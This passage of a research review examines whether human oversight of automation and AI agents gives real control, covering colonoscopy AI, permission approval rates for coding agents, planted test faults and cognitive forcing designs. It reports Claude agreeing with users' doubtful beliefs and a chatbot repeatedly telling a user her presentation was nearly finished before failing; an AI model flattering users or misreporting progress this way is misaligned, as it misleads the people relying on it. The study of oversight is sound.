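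The patients differed between the two periods, but the recorded differences explain little of the drop in detection. More of the later patients were men, which should have raised the rate because men have more adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to reduce the rate by 6 points, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points. The medians imply that it fell from a little over half to a little under half. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds of detection.

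A heavier workload is harder to rule out as an explanation for the drop. The four centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The national screening programme had stopped on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors who do many more examinations may look less thoroughly, and patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in unrecorded ways. Regression to the mean may also have contributed, because the drop was largest at the centres with the highest initial rates.

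In examinations with AI switched on, detection was 25.3%, no better than the same doctors had managed without it a few months before. Two explanations fit the three figures in the table. The doctors' unaided performance may have fallen, with the AI making up half the loss. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this explanation and suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because they compared it with doctors whom AI had already affected. Alternatively, busier clinics and different patients may have lowered detection on all days, with or without AI.

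"Deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so it seems unlikely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they had to work without the AI. That would be a change in attention, which might return quickly once the AI was permanently removed.

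The data also do not clearly show a drop in detection of the most dangerous growths. Doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm to patients.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Other teams have not found the same decline:

| Study | Doctors and setting | Comparison | Detection without AI |
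|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 doctors at four Polish centres | Before AI and on AI-free days afterwards | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | One Japanese centre | Over three years, with AI in half the rooms | Did not decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics | Before AI and after its removal | No significant change |

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 examinations by doctors who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. This second group's increase from the first phase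 to the last disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. The three with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall figure.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors in Norway after the AI was no longer available, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A drop in effort that comes from expecting AI help could therefore appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. For the less experienced doctors, the average examinations in the first and last phases were almost a year and a half apart, long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill.

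The Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a centre where the same doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, as in Poland. They compared matched groups of 2,356 patients each. Doctors who started with high detection rates got better even without AI, and the others showed no significant change. So alternating between working with and without AI does not always reduce unaided detection. But the study covered only one centre, and its authors included developers of the AI system.

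The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the Japanese study as reassuring. It also wrongly described the Polish decline as strongest among less experienced doctors after the AI had been withdrawn. All the Polish doctors were experienced, and the AI was still in use. Okumura's reply to critics, *Reply to Henry and East*, was more cautious and said that the studies differed too much in length, participants and methods for definitive conclusions. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London likewise said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there were several reasons not to blame AI alone for the Polish result. A later review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

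The Polish result is best treated as an unconfirmed warning. It concerns how much doctors can influence the outcome without AI, which matters when the AI is off or misses something. Neither Budzyń's team nor Pedersen's asked doctors whether they thought their own detection had changed, and neither varied how good the AI was. A doctor whose detection rate had dropped might not have noticed. At these rates, a doctor who did 50 examinations without AI would have found adenomas in about 11 patients, down from 14, and chance alone often produces a difference of three.

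### Officials who could overrule a score

The machine's mistakes are hard to count when people approve an agent's commands or look for adenomas. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault in a child-protection system made some of that system's mistakes visible. When someone there reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a county worker decides whether to investigate. Since 2016, a computer has shown the worker a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the child's risk of being removed from home within two years. Workers can go against the score, but for the highest scores they need a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

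For a time, the system calculated some scores from incorrect data. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores correctly and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, and apparently used these to notice that some scores made no sense.

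The county workers did much better than the programmers did with dangerous commands. A county worker handles one case at a time and has information the computer lacks, while a user on her fiftieth permission request of the day has little to go on but the command itself. The result shows that workers' decisions moved towards the corrected score, but it does not show that the children were better off, because the corrected score is also only a prediction.

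In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions in the same county. Workers disagreed with the computer about a third of the time. Following the scores alone would have produced a gap of about 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, but the workers reduced it to 9. Their effect on accuracy was less clear, so whether overriding helped depends partly on what the county wanted to achieve.

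In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked and reacted less to striking events.

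Frequent overrides can therefore be poor evidence of useful control. Judges who overrode the algorithm did determine what happened to defendants, so any who felt in control of the decision were right. But most would have been wrong to think their judgement improved on the algorithm's. A court that reports only how often judges depart from the recommendation doesn't show whether those departures improve decisions.

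### What an approval rate cannot show

Approval rates have the same problem. A reviewer who approves 95% of a system's actions may be carefully checking a system that is right 95% of the time, or may be hardly checking at all. The approval rate depends on the share of actions that are faulty (*f*), the share of those faults that the reviewer catches (*c*), and the share of good actions that she rejects (*a*).

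approval rate = (1 − f)(1 − a) + f(1 − c)

Three invented reviewers, each with 10,000 actions to check, all arrive at 95%:

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer | Fussy reviewer with a better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| Faults she rejects | 500 | 25 | 10 |
| Good actions she rejects | 0 | 475 | 490 |
| Faults she approves | 0 | 475 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% | 95% |

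The careless reviewer rejects one action in 20 without looking properly, so she catches one fault in 20 by luck. A manager who saw only the bottom row could not distinguish her from the careful reviewer, who catches every fault. The fussy reviewer misses most faults, but few get through because her system makes few.

Even when the share of faults that people catch is known, the approval rate is not enough to work out how many commands are faulty. Suppose that Claude Code users catch 13.6% of faulty commands, as the testers did, and approve 97% of requests. Almost none of the commands may be faulty if users reject requests mainly because they have changed their minds. But if every rejection is a genuine catch, about 22% of commands are faulty, since 0.22 × 0.136 is about 0.03. The approval rate alone does not rule out this higher figure, though it is far-fetched for commands as dangerous as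 the planted one.

Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. Between Anthropic's two posts, rejections fell from 7% of requests to 3%. The agent may have improved, users may have become less careful, or the mix of requests may have changed. In the reviewer example, the first two happened together. By June 2026, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The approval rate excludes actions allowed in these ways, which are the ones people supervise least.

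To separate these explanations, a company needs to know which actions were faulty. It can plant harmless test faults among real requests and count how many its reviewers reject. It can also have specialists recheck a random sample of approved and rejected actions to learn how often the system errs and how often reviewers reject good work. Before telling reviewers the results, the company can ask how many planted faults they think they caught, to see whether they judge their own reliability accurately.

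## Tests of what users think they know and achieve

A company that plants test faults can ask its reviewers how many they caught and compare their answers with the actual number. Researchers have made similar comparisons for people's knowledge of everyday devices, programmers' speed and users' conversations with chatbots. The studies of devices and of learning to program with AI help tested understanding. The trials of programmers' speed concern productivity, and the studies of chatbot users mainly show how satisfied or capable people feel. None of these researchers asked people how much control they had over an automated system and then measured how much they actually had.

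### Explaining how a device works

People use zips every day, but many find that they can't explain how one works. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this kind of overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge.
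2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked, showing how each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

In several versions of this procedure, people rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This difference suggests that the ratings didn't fall simply because writing an answer makes people more modest.

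The fall in ratings still only compares two self-ratings, and people may have understood the question differently the second time. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. So a person who first rates her understanding highly may be right about her ability to use the device.

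Operators could easily make the same mistake. Someone who starts, stops and resets a system every day has good reason to feel that she knows it, but she mostly knows procedures. To predict what the system will do when a sensor fails, she needs to know how it works. Her job may never require her to explain that, and it was trying to explain that led Rozenblit and Keil's participants to lower their ratings.

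In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) examined the illusion of explanatory depth in explainable AI (AI systems that give reasons for their outputs). These reasons often concern a single decision. For example, a bank's system might tell an applicant that his income counted in his favour and his debts against him. He might then feel that he understands the system, but be unable to predict what it would decide if he earned 10% more. Asking him to predict several decisions would test his understanding.

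*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know things they would actually have to look up or ask an AI about, and predicts that this illusion will grow as answers become easier to get. This is plausible, but Rozenblit and Keil's experiments did not involve AI or vary how capable a device was.

### Learning a programming library with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people understand less of a program when an AI helps them write it. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks, and half also had a chat assistant that could write complete solutions. All of them then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the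 ideas behind the library.

The group with AI scored about 50% on the quiz and the group without it about 65%. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives it as 17%. It was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to supervise AI-written code. A likely reason is that people without AI had more practice. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, while people with AI typically ran into only one.

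The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants spent so long writing questions to the assistant that they lost the time it saved them.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
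|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

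The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the group without AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%. Copying the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so thinking about the code seems to be what matters.

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and published a summary of the experiment, says the analysis does not establish that the way people used AI caused their scores. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for explanations or for finished code.

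The participants' impressions go against the claim that people fail to notice when they understand less. Those without AI said they had learned more, and on average they were right. Some of those with AI wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But everyone gave these opinions after the quiz, and they may have learned from it what they didn't know, much as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did from writing an explanation. People at work rarely take a quiz on the code they just approved. If Shen and Tamkin had also asked participants to rate their learning before the quiz, they could have seen whether the AI group already knew it had learned less.

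Other trials have found both harm and benefit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes several of them:

- Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved the essays of people in a study of 117 participants, but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.
- A set of trials with 1,222 participants in total found that AI help improved people's immediate results and harmed their later work without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.
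- Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in a supervised experiment with 211 people. Those with access to an assistant did better on a later test without it, and most of the gain was still there a week later. The people who gained had mainly asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

Fan and colleagues also found that participants with ChatGPT did less to monitor their own progress. They call this *metacognitive laziness* (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). People who check their progress less often may become worse at judging how much they know. This would matter for the claim about automation, but finding less self-monitoring does not establish it. A researcher would have to ask people with and without AI to predict their test scores, then compare how far off the two groups were.

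The trials compared having an assistant with not having one, so they don't show what happens as AI improves. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in a chat window. They expect agents that write whole programs to reduce learning further, because users would have even less to do. This is reasonable for someone who never looks at the code, but an agent that explains its work well could also teach users better.

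### How much faster programmers think AI makes them

Programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them even when they record their own working time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 experienced developers, who had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For most tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude models from early 2025.

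The researchers defined the effect of AI as a change in average working time:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative result means that AI saved time. METR's follow-up (2026) later repeated the measurement with newer tools. The right-hand column below applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| Estimate or measurement | Effect on working time | Time with AI |
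|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial: developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| 2025 trial: economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| 2025 trial: machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| 2025 trial: developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| 2025 trial: measured | +19% (plausible range +2% to +39%) | 119 minutes |
| Follow-up: ten developers from the first trial | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 82 minutes |
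| Follow-up: newly recruited developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 96 minutes |

In the 2025 trial, the developers thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time, but tasks took about a fifth longer with it. They knew how long each task had taken, because they had reported the times themselves. But each developer did only about 15 tasks, roughly half with AI, and the tasks varied in length. A 19% difference is hard to notice in so few tasks, just as the Polish doctors could hardly have noticed a few missed adenomas. The developers also never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

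They may also have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. Shen and Tamkin's participants found the programming easier with AI, although they did not finish significantly sooner.

The developers misjudged their productivity, not their influence, and the trial did not test how well they understood the code. But if experienced people misjudge how much a tool adds to their work, there is reason to be somewhat cautious about a reviewer's opinion of how much she adds.

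### Why the 2025 slowdown does not describe today's tools

METR was worried from the start that readers would conclude from the slowdown that AI tools were not useful in general, a risk it mentions in a post on how it communicates its research (METR, 2025). The trial covered experienced developers working on large projects that they knew very well, where an AI had relatively little to add. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They also warned that later models might speed up the same developers.

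The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Its results lean towards a time saving, although both plausible ranges include no effect. METR thinks the results probably understate the benefit, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them by hand.

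Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the other seven. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 1.5 hours, or 15%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the study, the measured saving will be zero.

METR had reduced pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off other developers. Working time was also harder to record, because people who used agents often did something else while they waited. METR therefore considers its data "only very weak evidence" of how much the benefit had grown, but thinks AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year before. Tools have continued to improve since then, so the 2025 slowdown is now mainly useful as evidence about self-assessment.

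Even that evidence may be out of date. If the ten returning developers still believed that AI saved them 20% of their time, they would be roughly right by the new estimate of 18%, even if their judgement had not improved. METR still considers developers' reports of very large savings unreliable.

A person can also really save time while creating work or problems for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, compares surveys with *telemetry*, the records that software collects as people work. In 2025, most developers in a large survey felt that AI had boosted their work, while telemetry showed that time spent reviewing code changes was rising steeply. By May 2026, telemetry from 22,000 developers showed that individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than those gains.

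This is a reason to ask reviewers and customers, as well as the programmer who feels faster, about the benefits of AI. The figures come from Faros AI, which has a commercial interest in such measurements, and they do not establish that AI caused the problems. Growth rates can also make a small problem look large. A rise from one to two incidents per thousand changes is a doubling, but 998 of every thousand changes still cause no incident.

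### What users approve of in conversations with Claude

People may also misjudge how a conversation with an AI has affected their beliefs and decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might send a public comment that an AI drafted for her without noticing that it weakens her position.

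A transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they do afterwards, so the researchers mainly looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these harms. They also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written for her. AI models did the grading. Over 95% of their grades were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

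| Kind of harm | What creates the potential for it | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes things up | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands many personal decisions to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

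The most common severe problem appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, which would mean 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because users who regret something may never go back and say so.

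The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This held even when there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs. But when users had acted against their values or taken on judgements that were not their own, the share was well below average.

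The difference makes sense, since people who have come to believe something false don't know it is false, while people who regret a message know something went wrong. In the most common pattern of false belief, users brought a doubtful belief to the conversation, Claude agreed with it, and they built on it. But the researchers often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, so the low approval for those conversations was partly a result of the method. They would mostly have missed harmful actions that nobody regretted.

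These ratings measure satisfaction. They show that users can approve of conversations that leave them understanding the world less well, but not whether those users felt in control. The Plan Mode study showed that satisfaction is a poor guide to control. The study of Claude is also of little use for understanding people who supervise agents at work, because someone whose AI agrees that her partner is a narcissist has a different problem from someone who approves a faulty database command.

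Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, while the models were improving. Sharma and colleagues can't tell what caused the rise, so it doesn't show that better AI disempowers people more. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models also make fewer basic mistakes, so users may send fewer ratings about those, and troubling conversations would then make up a larger share of the ratings.

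### Feeling more capable

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (July 2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues report on interviews with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The researchers, most of them from Google and a research firm, visited people at home or at work in 2025 and asked how AI had changed their lives. Participants most often reported a greater sense of *agency*, which here means the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them.

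One American business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do the work herself. She kept using it because she felt that AI had raised her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. Other participants also kept using chatbots after serious errors. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people may decide whether to use a chatbot more by how capable it makes them feel than by how reliable it is.

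If that is right, errors may correct an inflated sense of capability less than one would expect. But the study cannot show whether the sense is inflated. A participant in Singapore said AI had helped her communicate better at work, and linked this to higher pay and more respect. She may well be right, but nobody knows how her career would have gone without AI. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some gains may be illusory, or consist of greater confidence without new skills or material benefits.

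Agency in this sense is also broader than felt control. Beacock and colleagues distinguish it from a direct feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences, including over the AI itself. The business owner felt more capable in her life although she could not make the chatbot finish her presentation. One could compare her to a manager who achieves more with a talented but unreliable assistant than she could alone, and who has no illusion about the assistant.

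Participants with unpredictable lives or little support from others tended to report the largest gains. Some confident people in stable circumstances reported none, including a man in Singapore who had always felt that he had a say in his career, health and friendships. The researchers chose the primary participants because they used AI daily, so people who had tried chatbots and given up had no chance to report a loss.

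Many participants who felt more capable also worried about losing skills. One American noticed that he wanted to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and feared that he was "getting dumb". Few felt any more able to influence governments, the labour market or AI itself, and a German participant described being powerless to stop what AI would do to society. These participants felt more in charge of their own lives but did not think this gave them a say in where the technology was going, so Boudreaux's fear that people might lose collective influence without noticing does not fit them well.

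## Trials of remedies and the law on human oversight

A remedy can close the gap between the control people feel and the influence they have. It can increase their influence, often by helping them understand the system, or it can show them how little influence they have. A remedy that only makes people feel more in control widens the gap. Researchers have tested several remedies by letting automation fail and recording what people did. They measured influence and sometimes understanding, but rarely asked people how much control they felt they had.

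### Displays that show what automation is doing

Air traffic controllers' displays usually show aircraft from above, so controllers can't tell at a glance whether one is climbing towards another. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. A computer aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart, such as telling one of them to climb. After several rounds of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought the aircraft too close to a third one. Half the participants also had a side view, which showed the aircraft's heights and the recommended path.

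Participants without the side view did much worse when the aid first failed than when it worked. Those with the side view had a much smaller drop, answered more questions about the traffic correctly, and did slightly better even when the advice was good. The display therefore improved understanding and influence. Trapsilawati did not test how people coped with failures of a less automated aid, so the result doesn't show that better displays remove the lumberjack effect.

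Wickens uses the word *transparency* both for an explanation of what the automation is doing and why, and for a clear view of the data it works from. The side view mainly gave controllers the data, so they could check the advice against the traffic. An explanation may be less useful if the automation's reasoning is sensible but rests on a false premise.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's advice

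In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report an experiment in which explanations did little to protect people from an AI's mistakes. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, suggested replacements, and gave the carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing another. Participants could have caught this mistake by noticing that, say, the rice on the plate was missing from the AI's list.

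Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three *cognitive forcing functions*, designs meant to make people think at the moment of decision. In the first, participants answered before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. In the second, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them:

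| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trusted the AI (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
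| Found the task difficult (1–5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected, giving people more influence where it was most needed. Even so, people with no AI did nearly twice as well on the questions the AI got wrong.

The forcing designs did not improve results overall, which implies that people did slightly worse with them when the AI was right. Based on the figures in the table, they answered about 67% of those questions correctly, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. If these rates held while the AI improved to being right 95% of the time, people using the forcing designs would choose correctly 65% of the time and the others 69%. This calculation is rough because a gap of a few points could be due to chance. But it shows how a remedy that gives people more influence could make results worse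 as a system improves, unless the remaining mistakes are especially serious.

Buçinca and colleagues write that participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings only partly support this. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but they did not find the task harder, and their slightly lower trust and liking could be due to chance. Participants who trusted and liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong, perhaps because they were more willing to follow it. People might dislike the designs more at work, where they would face the same delay hundreds of times, than in the experiment, where they answered only 13 questions with each design.

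People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of them who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. For the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so the size of the gap in benefit depends on the measure.

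### Giving the task back for a while

Another way to keep people alert is to let them do the automated task themselves occasionally. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects US Navy research on *adaptive automation*, which passes tasks back and forth between person and machine. In several of the experiments, participants in a simple flight simulator tracked a target, managed fuel and watched for engine malfunctions.

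People without flying experience detected over 75% of engine malfunctions when they watched the engines themselves, but about 32% when automation monitored them and people only had to catch what it missed. Experienced pilots' detection rate also fell with automation, but only from about 70% to 55%.

Researchers then gave some participants the engine task back for ten minutes. In the ten minutes after the automation resumed, these participants caught about 60% of the malfunctions it missed, twice the share caught by people who never got the task back. The advantage faded after that. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports that the remedy worked whether everyone got the task back or only those who had monitored poorly.

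This is good evidence that a short period of manual work can increase people's influence for a while. It may have worked by giving participants practice or by reminding them that engines can malfunction. In another of the Navy experiments, preliminary results suggested that people did worse when control changed hands more often. The drop in performance was smaller if they decided when to switch.

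*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a review of 35 studies of adaptive automation, estimates that it modestly improves safety and the handling of failures, with an effect of about 0.30 (plausible range 0.05 to 0.55) on the scale where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. These figures are approximate, and they don't isolate the benefit of giving tasks back to people, because some of the studies compared adaptive automation with manual work instead of fixed automation.

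Johnson found no study that measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two studies tested manual performance after people had used adaptive automation, and one found no difference while the other found a slight decline. The Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies, in which doctors alternated between working with and without AI, also had conflicting results.

Letting operators decide when to take a task back could also increase their sense of control more than their actual influence. Johnson cites research in which people under high stress were more self-confident when they chose when to switch than when the system chose. That confidence would be justified only if they chose good moments.

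### Planted faults

Planted faults could keep reviewers alert by making faults less rare. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a bag, then tells the screener that the weapon was not real.

Rarity alone can make people miss things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked participants to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

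The 2007 experiments also suggest that practice can increase false alarms. Rarity had mostly made people less willing to report a target, without making them worse at telling targets from other objects, and practice made them more willing again. Even a few false alarms matter when a system is very reliable. In the earlier example of a reviewer with two systems, spoiling just 2 good actions in 10,000 cancelled everything she added to System B.

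Planted faults are most clearly useful for measurement. System B's reviewer checks 200 actions a day and meets a real fault about once every five working days. Suppose the company plants one harmless fault a day, and she catches 10 of the first 50. Her detection rate is then about 20%, with a plausible range of 11% to 33%. This takes ten weeks to measure, whereas comparing reviewed with unreviewed work would take 14 years. The estimate applies to real faults only if the planted ones are as hard to spot.

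Planted faults could even create an illusion of control. She will catch a fault about every four working days, but only one catch in six will be a real fault, so she will prevent harm about once every five weeks. If the company never tells her which faults it planted, she may believe that every catch prevented harm. If it tells her about each planted fault afterwards, including those she missed, she can judge her own influence more accurately.

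### The cliff-edge proposal

All these remedies try to make people better supervisors. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, would rather avoid creating the supervisor's job. Their *cliff-edge principle* is that designers should leave a person in active control of a task until automation can do all of it with perfect reliability, then automate it completely. They think the worst problems arise in between, when automation does most of the task but relies on a person to take over. They make an exception for narrow functions that people don't consciously control, such as a car's stability control.

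A strict cliff edge, where people do the work until automation takes it over completely, would largely remove the illusion of control. This is because people would see what their actions achieved before the change, and nobody would have a nominal role that made them feel in charge after it.

The main drawback of waiting is that people would go without the benefits in the meantime. Young and Stanton expect it to take several decades before a car can drive itself with no human to fall back on. They acknowledge model-based estimates that automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They question whether these estimates account for the problems people have with automation, but accept that holding it back also has a downside.

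To reduce that drawback, they propose using the same technology to inform people instead of replacing them. For example, adaptive cruise control uses sensors to keep a safe distance from the car in front. Those sensors could instead warn the driver that she is too close and leave her to control the speed. This might not work perfectly either, because drivers who can see better may take more risks.

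An experiment with a simulated robotic arm supports informing people. According to Wickens, some participants steered the arm by hand, some had a line on the screen showing the best path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line. After six correct runs, the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. The autopilot produced the best results in normal use but the worst after the failure. The line alone improved on purely manual control and did little harm when it was wrong.

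Other evidence goes against a strict cliff edge. Endsley and Kiris favoured intermediate levels of automation in their 1995 experiment, and the nuclear operators in Jamieson and Skraaning's study had better situation awareness with more automation. Perfect reliability is also an extreme standard. System B, with its reviewer, lets through 8 faults per 10,000 actions. A company that waited for it to be perfect would be worse off if its staff made more faults than that doing the same work by hand. The principle makes most sense when failures are catastrophic and people do the job well unaided.

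### Proposals for AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that people will be supervising imperfect AI agents and need help to do it well. Their position paper of August 2026 proposes changes both to the agents and to the workplaces that use them. The authors ran no trials, but other researchers have tested some of the ideas or something close to them:

| Proposal | Closest test | Result |
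|---|---|---|
| Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's | Buçinca's meal experiment | People corrected more of the AI's mistakes |
| Reviewers choose whether and when to see the output | The same experiment | Similar benefit |
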